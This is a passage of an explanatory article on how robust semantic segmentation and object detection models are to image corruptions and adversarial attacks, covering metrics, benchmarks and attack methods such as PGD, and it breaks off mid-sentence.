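# Robustness of semantic segmentation and object detection models: benchmarks of adversarial attacks and image corruptions across many architectures

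## What segmentation and detection models do, and how their robustness is measured

Semantic segmentation and object detection are two of the main tasks in computer vision. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. A detection model finds objects and gives each one a bounding box, a class and a confidence score. Autonomous driving and medical image analysis rely on both. Researchers mostly judge these models by their clean performance, the score on unaltered test images from the same distribution as the training images. Robustness is how much of that score remains when fog or sensor noise degrades the images, or when someone alters them to make the model fail.

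Segmentation and detection models have performed steadily better on clean images over the past decade. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a pair of benchmarks from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tested 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors and found that the robustness of newer models had not improved at nearly the same rate as their clean performance. Interpreting such results requires knowing what the models consist of, what the scores measure, and how the tests alter the images.

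### Backbones and heads

Nearly every model in this literature has two parts. The backbone turns the image into features, a coarse grid of numbers describing what is present around each location. The head turns the features into pixel labels or boxes. Developers usually pre-train the backbone on image classification, attach a head, and then train the whole network on segmentation or detection. The parts are largely interchangeable, so the same ResNet-50 can be combined with a segmentation head such as PSPNet or a detection head such as DETR. When two models differ in robustness, the cause may therefore be the backbone, the head, or the pre-training.

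Convolutional backbones slide small learned filters over the image, so features in early layers depend on a small neighbourhood, and only those in deep layers depend on a wide one. ResNet is the standard older family (the number in ResNet-50 counts layers), and ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. Transformer backbones cut the image into patches and use attention, which computes each patch's new features as a weighted mix of other patches' features, with weights that depend on the content. Swin restricts attention to local windows and shifts them from layer to layer so that information can spread. MiT, the backbone of the segmentation model SegFormer, comes in six sizes from B0 to B5.

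Detectors also differ in how they predict boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO series, skip the proposal step and predict classes and boxes directly at every location of the feature grid. Both designs produce many overlapping boxes for one object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one. Query-based detectors, which began with DETR in 2020, start from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query collects information from the image by attention and outputs one box or "no object". *SemSegBench & DetecBench* mistakenly lists RetinaNet as a two-stage detector in its appendix.

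### What mIoU and mAP count

The standard segmentation score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, let TP be the pixels that the model correctly gives that class, FP the pixels it wrongly gives that class, and FN the pixels of that class it misses. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

and mIoU is the average over classes. Take a 10 × 10 image with 90 road pixels and 10 person pixels. The model finds 6 of the person pixels, labels the other 4 as road, and labels 2 road pixels as person. For the person class the IoU is 6/(6+2+4) = 0.50. For road it is 88/(88+4+2) = 0.94. The mIoU is 0.72, although 94% of the pixels carry the right label. Small classes weigh as much as large ones, which is the point of the measure. Over a whole test set, one does not average the scores of single images: as *Real-Time Segmentation Networks should be Latency Aware* (2020) spells out,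 the intersections and unions of a class are summed over all images first, and the division comes last.

Detection uses mean average precision, or mAP, which takes more steps. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the version that goes with MS-COCO, the most common detection dataset, with 80 object categories:

1. Rank all boxes of one class by confidence. Match each to a true box of that class if their IoU exceeds a threshold, using each true box at most once. Unmatched predictions count as false positives.
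2. Going down the ranking, compute precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far).
3. At each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, take the best precision available at that recall or higher. The average of these values is the average precision, AP.
4. Repeat for IoU thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and average over thresholds and classes.

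Suppose a test set holds two cars, and a detector outputs three boxes. The first, with confidence 0.9, overlaps car A with an IoU of 0.82. The second, with confidence 0.8, covers empty road. The third, with confidence 0.6, overlaps car B with an IoU of 0.62. At IoU thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the first box gives precision 1 at recall 0.5, and the third gives precision 2/3 at recall 1, so AP is 0.83. From 0.65 to 0.80, only car A counts as found, and AP drops to 0.50. From 0.85 to 0.95, no box matches a car, and AP is 0. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.45.

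AP depends on how detections are ranked by confidence as well as on where the boxes are. If the false alarm had had a confidence of 0.3, AP at the lowest threshold would have been 1. A disturbance can therefore lower mAP by making the model miss objects, misplace boxes or detect objects that aren't there, or merely by changing the order of the confidences.

### Common corruptions

The usual test of robustness to ordinary image degradation comes from classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 synthetic degradations, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

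| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus; a frosted pane; a fast-moving camera; rapid movement towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice on the lens; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting conditions; local stretching; enlarged low-resolution images; lossy storage |

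Some corruptions vary at random within a severity (each fog cloud is unique to its image), but none depends on the model under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model performs on degradations it has not seen. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Some later benchmarks report the lowest score across corruptions instead, as *SemSegBench & DetecBench* does with its Generalization Ability Measure (GAM).

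Researchers must also choose whether to measure robustness by the score under corruption or by the loss of score relative to clean images, and the choice can affect whether one architecture appears more robust than another. Hendrycks and Dietterich normalised each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. On that scale, AlexNet has a mean corruption error of 100 and ResNet-50 has one of 76.7. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), and when they counted only the errors that corruption added, the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet almost disappeared.

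The 15 corruptions treat the image as flat, so fog lies as thickly over a nearby car as over a distant hill. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use scene geometry. Their fog follows the standard optical model

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1-t(x)), \qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R$ is the clean image, $A$ the atmospheric light, $d$ the distance to the camera and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. With $\beta$ = 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its own light, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. For focus blur the program splits the scene into depth layers and blurs each according to its distance from the layer in focus. For motion blur it turns the image into a cloud of 3D points, moves a virtual camera through it and merges the views, so that near objects smear more than far ones.

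COCO photographs come without depth data, so for them Kar and colleagues used depth predicted by the MiDaS network, and the realism of the corrupted images depends on the quality of those predictions. The name "3D" is also slightly misleading, because three of the eight "3D" corruptions in the GAM score for detectors are noise types that use no geometry (low-light noise, ISO noise and colour quantization).

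### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack looks for the most damaging change to one particular image and one particular model. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the image, $y$ for the correct output and $L$ for a loss that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y).$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The usual budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the image as a whole, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

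The sizes of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets can't be compared directly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 64 for ℓ2. The 64 is probably on the 0–255 scale, because the benchmark's notation also shortens 8/255 to 8. If so, spreading the ℓ2 budget evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image changes each colour value by about 0.07 on that scale, roughly a hundredth of the change the ℓ∞ attack allows. A model that performs better under the ℓ2 attack may therefore have faced a much smaller perturbation.

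White-box attacks, which use the model's weights, solve the problem with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

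$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big).$$

Clipping keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and within the valid range from 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same update from a random starting point inside the budget, $x_0 = x + u$, where each entry of $u$ is drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form of PGD standard.

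If the red value of one pixel is 120, with $\varepsilon$ = 8, $\alpha$ = 5 and a positive gradient, FGSM sets the value to 128 and stops. BIM moves it to 125 and recomputes the gradient on the changed image. If the gradient is still positive, BIM moves the value to 130 and clips it to 128. If the gradient has turned negative, BIM returns the value to 120, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step. PGD might start from a random offset of −6, at 114, and with two positive gradients move to 119 and then 124. Each attack updates all the other values in the image at the same time. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the attack shrinks the total perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it exceeds that length.

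The same machinery serves as a defence. In adversarial training, developers attack each training image as they go and train on the result, which amounts to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

with $\theta$ the model's weights. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that networks need much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

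### Why an attack score is only an upper bound

A model's worst-case score is its score under the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. An attack finds one allowed perturbation, which may not be the most damaging one. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case score, and a better attack may lower it. For example, if a model's measured robustness is 40%, its worst-case score is 40% or less.

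Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based method would do much better. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. They fixed both and added two attacks of other kinds to form a suite called AutoAttack. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 published defences, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The accuracy measured with plain PGD is therefore nearly right for many models but far too high for some, so a weak attack can distort the ranking of models as well as their measured accuracies.

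The badly wrong cases mostly involve gradient masking, where a model seems robust because its gradients mislead the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes, including operations without a usable gradient and deliberate randomness. Gradient masking can also happen by accident. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a thousand doesn't change its decisions, but it brings the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein got a far more accurate robustness estimate for one CIFAR-10 model just by dividing its scores by a constant.

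A later case shows how far measured accuracy can fall when the attack improves but the budget stays the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a classifier defence that combines predictions from several noisy copies of an image. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 62% under AutoAttack and 54% under PGD with 500 steps. It fell to 33% when the attack was computed on a variant of the model that combines predictions more simply and then applied to the real model. Averaging gradients over the defence's randomness and tuning the attack further reduced it to 11%. An earlier version of the evaluation reported wrong results because a bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the allowed size. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the perturbations stay within the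 budget, so evaluations need to check that too.

Adversarial training has performed much better in such re-tests than other empirical defences. The worry is smaller in one respect for undefended segmentation models, because if an attack already reduces mIoU to nearly zero, a stronger attack can't reduce it much further.

### Why results from classification may not carry over

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, which give one label per image. A segmentation model gives hundreds of thousands, and an attack has to change as many of them as possible with one perturbation. The obvious attack loss, cross-entropy averaged over pixels, is poorly suited to this because it can increase a lot without changing any labels. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 on a pixel that is already wrong adds 2.3 to that pixel's loss, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 on a correct pixel,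 which may flip the label, adds only 0.8. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early attacks of this sort created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, which attacks that reweight the pixels have since corrected. With detectors, the problem is that raising the training loss need not lower mAP by a corresponding amount. The loss combines class errors with box-position errors and depends on how the training procedure pairs predicted boxes with objects, which differs between Faster R-CNN and DETR. mAP depends on overlap thresholds and on a confidence ranking across the whole test set. Attacks designed for detectors exist, but they often need adapting to each architecture. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* therefore used plain BIM and PGD on its detectors to keep the comparison uniform, and acknowledges that this may miss weaknesses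 specific to detection.

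## The first corruption benchmarks, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, two German groups tested detection and segmentation models on the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for classifiers. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) at the University of Tübingen tested detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. Kamann and Rother (2019) at Heidelberg University tested segmentation models in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, and the conference version followed in 2020. Both groups kept the corruptions out of the training data and wanted to know which parts of a network matter for robustness.

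### Detectors on corrupted images

Michaelis and colleagues created PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C by applying the 15 standard corruptions, at five severities each, to the test images of PASCAL VOC (fairly simple photographs of everyday objects), MS-COCO, and Cityscapes (street scenes with many small objects). The original corruption code expected square images of a fixed size, so they rewrote it for images of any shape and released it as a software package. They also set aside four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning models, so that developers could keep the 15 standard ones for the final test.

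Let $P_{c,s}$ be a detector's score on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages this score over all 75 combinations, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the average by the clean score:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{clean}}.$$

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL-C (80.5 fell to 48.6), 50% on COCO-C (36.3 to 18.2) and 33% on Cityscapes-C (36.4 to 12.2). The PASCAL figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because on PASCAL a box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.50, while the other two scores are averages over thresholds up to 0.95.

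On COCO-C the group compared several backbones and heads. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to also predict each object's outline. Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes in successive stages, and Hybrid Task Cascade combines the two. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. Deformable convolutions adapt their sampling positions to the image content.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
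|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32 groups | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64 groups | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 56.1% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
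| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, 64 groups | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

A stronger backbone improved Faster R-CNN about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNeXt-101 added 5.0 points of mAP on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN's more elaborate head helped less under corruption, adding 4.1 points over Faster R-CNN on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Among the three detectors with about 40 mAP on clean images, Cascade R-CNN scored 20.1 on corrupted images, while those with a larger or deformable backbone scored 22.3 and 22.4.

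Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't recover information that the backbone has already lost. That is plausible, but mAP itself may be part of the explanation, since a cascade mainly refines box positions, which helps only for objects the detector still finds. The evidence is also thin in places. All the head comparisons use ResNet-50, and Hybrid Task Cascade, by far the best model under corruption, had extra training data and a stronger backbone as well as a new head.

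How much a corruption hurt detection depended little on how much it changed the pixels. Across the corruptions in PASCAL-C, Faster R-CNN did slightly better on those with larger pixel changes (a correlation of 0.45 between rPC and the root mean square change). Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduces performance.

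### Training on stylised images

The Tübingen group also tested whether training on stylised images makes detectors more robust. An earlier study had found that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, and that training on stylised images made them more robust. The group used a style-transfer program to replace the texture of each training photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting, keeping the objects and labels the same. They then trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary photographs, stylised ones, or both. Each cell in the table below gives the clean score, the mPC and, in brackets, the rPC.

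| Training images | PASCAL-C | COCO-C | Cityscapes-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 → 48.6 (60%) | 36.3 → 18.2 (50%) | 36.4 → 12.2 (33%) |
| Stylised | 68.0 → 50.0 (74%) | 21.5 → 14.1 (66%) | 28.5 → 14.7 (52%) |
| Both | 80.4 → 56.2 (70%) | 34.6 → 20.4 (59%) | 36.3 → 17.2 (47%) |

Training on both the original images and their stylised copies gave the highest score under corruption on all three datasets, but lowered the score on clean images by 0.1 points for PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes and 1.7 for COCO. Some of the gain could come from extra training, because adding the copies doubles the training set and the study has no control trained equally long on ordinary photographs. Stylising only the ImageNet images used for pre-training helped less. The best variant on PASCAL-C raised mPC from 45.7 to 50.6, and a different variant was best on COCO-C, raising it from 15.5 to 16.2.

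The gains carried over to the harder conditions tested outside the group's own benchmark. On Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with carefully rendered fog, the thickest fog cut the ordinary detector's score from 36.4 to 18.7, but the detector trained on both kinds of image fell only from 36.3 to 26.2. On BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, detectors trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day with either training set. At night, the ordinary detector scored 21.5 and the one trained on both kinds of image scored 22.5. Rain made almost no difference, but many of the "rainy" images just show wet roads.

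Stylisation seems to produce these gains because it is a strong form of data augmentation, with the network's preference for shape mostly a by-product. The original explanation was that stylised images teach a network to rely on shape, which makes it robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this systematically and found that a stronger preference for shape did not predict robustness. This finding does not affect the benefit that Michaelis and colleagues measured.

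### Segmentation models on corrupted images

Kamann and Rother tested each model on almost 400,000 corrupted images, made from the validation sets of Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K (varied scenes with 150 classes). Of their 19 corruptions, 16 come from the collection of Hendrycks and Dietterich, though without zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation. They found that collection unrealistic in places and added three effects of real cameras:

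- noise that is stronger in dark pixels than in bright ones,
- lens blur that grows towards the edges of the image, computed with optical design software (they call it PSF blur and used it only on Cityscapes),
- barrel distortion, which bends the image and its labels together.

Their measures start from the degradation $D = 1 - \mathrm{mIoU}$ and compare a model $f$ with a reference model. Corruption degradation (CD) compares the two models' total degradation, and relative corruption degradation (rCD) compares only what the corruption adds:

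$$\mathrm{CD}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}^{ref}},\qquad \mathrm{rCD}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(D_{s,c}^f-D_{clean}^f\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(D_{s,c}^{ref}-D_{clean}^{ref}\big)}.$$

Values below 100% mean the model is more robust than the reference. Both formulas adapt the corruption errors defined for classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Kamann and Rother counted only the three mildest severities of noise because noise did so much damage.

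### How absolute and relative measures can disagree

Two models from the study show how much depends on the choice of measure. ICNet, a fast network for high-resolution images, scores 65.9 mIoU on clean Cityscapes images and 45.8 under motion blur. ResNet-38, a larger network, scores 77.5 and 54.6. With ICNet as the reference,

$$\mathrm{CD}=\frac{100-54.6}{100-45.8}=\frac{45.4}{54.2}=84\%,\qquad \mathrm{rCD}=\frac{77.5-54.6}{65.9-45.8}=\frac{22.9}{20.1}=114\%.$$

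ResNet-38 is more robust than ICNet by CD, because it labels blurred images better. It is less robust by rCD, because blur lowers its score by 22.9 points and ICNet's by only 20.1. The ratio that Michaelis and colleagues use would again rank ResNet-38 slightly higher, since it keeps 70.5% of its clean score and ICNet keeps 69.5%. Two measures called "relative" can therefore rank the same pair differently, depending on whether they subtract the clean score or divide by it.

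Subtracting the corrupted score from the clean score can penalise good models when a corruption is severe. If noise drives two models close to zero, each loses nearly its whole clean score, so the model with the higher clean score appears less robust. Dividing the corrupted score by the clean score can reward a model for performing poorly on clean images. For example, the COCO detector trained only on stylised images has a higher rPC than the ordinary detector (66% against 50%), although it detects objects less well on both clean and corrupted images. The score under corruption is the safest guide for choosing a model to use. Relative measures can help show whether a design resists corruption beyond being better in general, but they should be reported with the clean score.

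### Robustness and clean performance

Kamann and Rother mainly studied DeepLabv3+, then one of the best segmentation models. They trained it with six convolutional backbones: the lightweight MobileNet-V2, two ResNets, and three sizes of Xception, a network that filters each feature channel separately before mixing the channels. They also tested six other segmentation models, mostly with weights that other developers had released. The table shows some of the Cityscapes results in mIoU, averaged over severities. Its last column is the average over all the study's corruptions except PSF blur.

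| Model | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Fog | Mean, 18 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 49.0 | 6.4 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 47.4 | 33.4 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 56.3 | 13.2 | 37.4 | 11.9 | 55.1 | 41.1 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 45.1 |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 44.6 | 8.4 | 34.0 | 6.3 | 27.3 | 28.6 |
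| PSPNet | 78.8 | 53.2 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 8.4 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 58.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 | 39.6 |

Noise and snow severely reduced every model's accuracy, even with the two strongest noise levels left out. The lens blur barely affected DeepLabv3+ (with Xception-71, its score fell only from 78.6 to 76.4), which suggests that the standard blurs are much harsher than the blur from an ordinary lens. The effect of noise also depended on the dataset. Under Gaussian noise, Xception-71 averaged 14.9 on Cityscapes but 56.6 on PASCAL VOC, partly because the same noise setting produces a lower signal-to-noise ratio on Cityscapes (13.2 at the mildest severity, compared with 18.6 on PASCAL VOC).

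Within DeepLabv3+, the backbones that scored higher on clean images mostly lost less under corruption. MobileNet-V2 lost 38.6 points on average, while Xception-71 started higher and lost 33.5. Xception-71 was the most robust backbone on all three datasets. The exceptions to the trend in rCD were Xception-65 on PASCAL VOC and the ResNets on ADE20K.

Kamann and Rother present this as the opposite of what Hendrycks and Dietterich found for classifiers, whose relative robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier comparison was across different architectures. When Kamann and Rother compared their six other segmentation models across architectures, those that scored higher on clean images mostly scored higher under corruption too, but they also tended to lose slightly more points. ICNet lost 37 points on average, and GSCNN, the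 best model on clean images, lost 41. PSPNet and DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 scored almost the same on clean images but differed by ten points under corruption.

Some of that gap may come from differences in training or processing rather than architecture. The DeepLabv3+ models shared one training recipe, while the others came from several sources. The barrel distortion results also suggest such a difference, because every DeepLabv3+ backbone kept an mIoU above 65 while every other model fell below 44, including some that had matched DeepLabv3+ on clean images.

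### Changing one component at a time

To separate the effects of single components, Kamann and Rother changed one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained the network, for 102 models in all. The design has several parts that they could remove or replace:

- **Atrous convolutions** in the backbone have gaps between their weights, so that a small filter covers a wide area. A 3 × 3 filter with a rate of 6 spans 13 × 13 positions.
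- **Atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP)** runs three such convolutions in parallel on the backbone's output, with rates of 6, 12 and 18, to capture objects of different sizes.
- **The dense prediction cell (DPC)** is an alternative to ASPP. A search program found it by trying many designs and keeping those with the best scores on clean images.
- **Global average pooling** adds a summary of the whole image alongside ASPP. The reference model does without it.
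- **The long-range link** passes early, detailed features from the backbone straight to the last stage of the network.

| Xception-71 on Cityscapes | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Mean, 18 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 57.9 | 7.7 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| Without ASPP | 73.9 | 59.5 | 18.5 | 39.9 | 43.8 |
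| DPC in place of ASPP | 78.8 | 59.4 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 41.7 |
| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 61.7 | 9.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Without the long-range link | 77.9 | 63.2 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 44.4 |

The variant with DPC had the best clean score and the worst average under corruption. The variant without ASPP had by far the worst clean score, yet it beat the DPC variant by two points on corrupted images. Clean scores therefore predict robustness poorly among these variants, although they predict it well across backbones.

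Kamann and Rother suspect that the search behind DPC overfitted to clean images. They also suggest that DPC captures fewer scales than ASPP, because its first convolution has a much smaller rate. DPC did the most harm on Xception-71, the backbone used in the search. With that backbone it also did harm on PASCAL VOC, where it raised CD to 106% on average. Its effects on other backbones were mixed. With ResNet-50 on Cityscapes, DPC improved the score under Gaussian noise from 6.5 to 10.7, and with MobileNet-V2 on ADE20K it helped against every corruption. Because DPC is only one searched component and its effects were so uneven, it is weak evidence about automatically designed networks in general.

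Atrous convolutions had a more consistent benefit on Cityscapes. Removing them lowered ResNet-101's score by 3.8 points under defocus blur. Under the mildest Gaussian noise, the drop was 8.0 points for ResNet-50, 10.8 for ResNet-101 and 12.2 for Xception-71. The study attributes the benefit under blur to neighbouring pixels in a blurred image carrying nearly the same signal, so a filter that skips some of them takes in more information. But on PASCAL VOC, atrous convolutions gave no protection against blur. Kamann and Rother attribute this to the dataset having few of the small, distant objects that models without atrous convolutions tend to miss on Cityscapes.

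The effect of global average pooling depended even more on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, it raised clean scores for every backbone, by up to 2.2 points, and also improved robustness. On Cityscapes, it lowered Xception-71's score under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 9.7. The long-range link made ResNet-101 more robust to noise but Xception-41 less so, perhaps because early features carry more of the noise. On ADE20K, most changes other than removing ASPP made hardly any difference.

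Kamann and Rother trained each variant once per dataset, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The larger effects on noise, which recur across several backbones, are probably real, but differences of about a point in the averages may not be.

### Later models

Both studies are limited mainly by their age, because every backbone they test is convolutional. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) extends the segmentation tests to newer models such as Mask2Former and InternImage. It describes Kamann and Rother's evaluation as limited to DeepLabv3+, which is true of the component tests, but the study also evaluated six other models. The large 2025 benchmarks include corruption tests of dozens of newer segmentation models and detectors, including transformers.

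The basic result still holds for newer detectors. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested medium-sized versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11 and the large version of RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based relative of DETR. They assigned each COCO validation image one type of corruption and raised its severity from 1 to 5, so only the severity changed between steps. The mAP of all four detectors fell at every step. When they tested YOLOv10 on one corruption at a time, the size of the drop varied widely, but for most corruptions it grew steadily with severity. The experiment included no older detectors, so it doesn't show whether newer ones lose less than Faster R-CNN did.

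Becker and colleagues also measured how well a detector's confidence reveals that an image is degraded. They used the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 50% is guessing. Warning scores based on the confidence of a RetinaNet variant reached 53% at the mildest severity and 78% at the strongest. A small network trained to recognise degradation from YOLOv10's backbone features reached 89% and 97%. The features thus hold clear signs of degradation that confidence scores reflect only weakly, and a detector can miss objects in a corrupted image without any warning in its output.

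## Attacks built for segmentation, and what they show about models trained to resist them

A model's score under attack, unlike its score under corruption, is a reliable measure of robustness only if the attack is strong. Early attacks on segmentation models were so weak that several models trained to resist attacks looked fairly robust when they had almost no robustness.

### The first tests

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked eight segmentation architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with FGSM and short iterative attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the main iterative attack took ten steps and pushed every pixel towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. One version of DeepLab v2 processes the image at three sizes and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. This version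 kept 53% of its clean IoU under FGSM and 21.5% under the iterative attack. Arnab and colleagues concluded that some architectures are inherently more robust, and recommended them for safety-critical uses.

Some of this robustness depended on the attack. One of the models, CRF-RNN, smooths its labels with a conditional random field, and Arnab and colleagues found that this step works much like gradient masking. They also found that recompressing an attacked image as a JPEG, or blurring it, made the attack far less harmful. But when they computed the attack from a gradient averaged over ten random versions of the transformation, JPEG compression and blur helped only marginally.

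Ten attack steps are also very few for segmentation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) later combined ten stronger attacks at the same budget and reduced every ordinarily trained model it tested to an mIoU of 0.00. It didn't test the multiscale DeepLab v2, so that model's lead over other architectures may have been partly real.

### Why cross-entropy wastes steps

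PGD adds up the gradients of all pixels and moves each colour value according to the sign of the sum. Pixels with large gradients therefore decide the direction. Suppose the model gives a pixel's true class $y$ the probability $p_y$, and let $u$ be the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the $K$ classes. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, bound the length of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to those scores:

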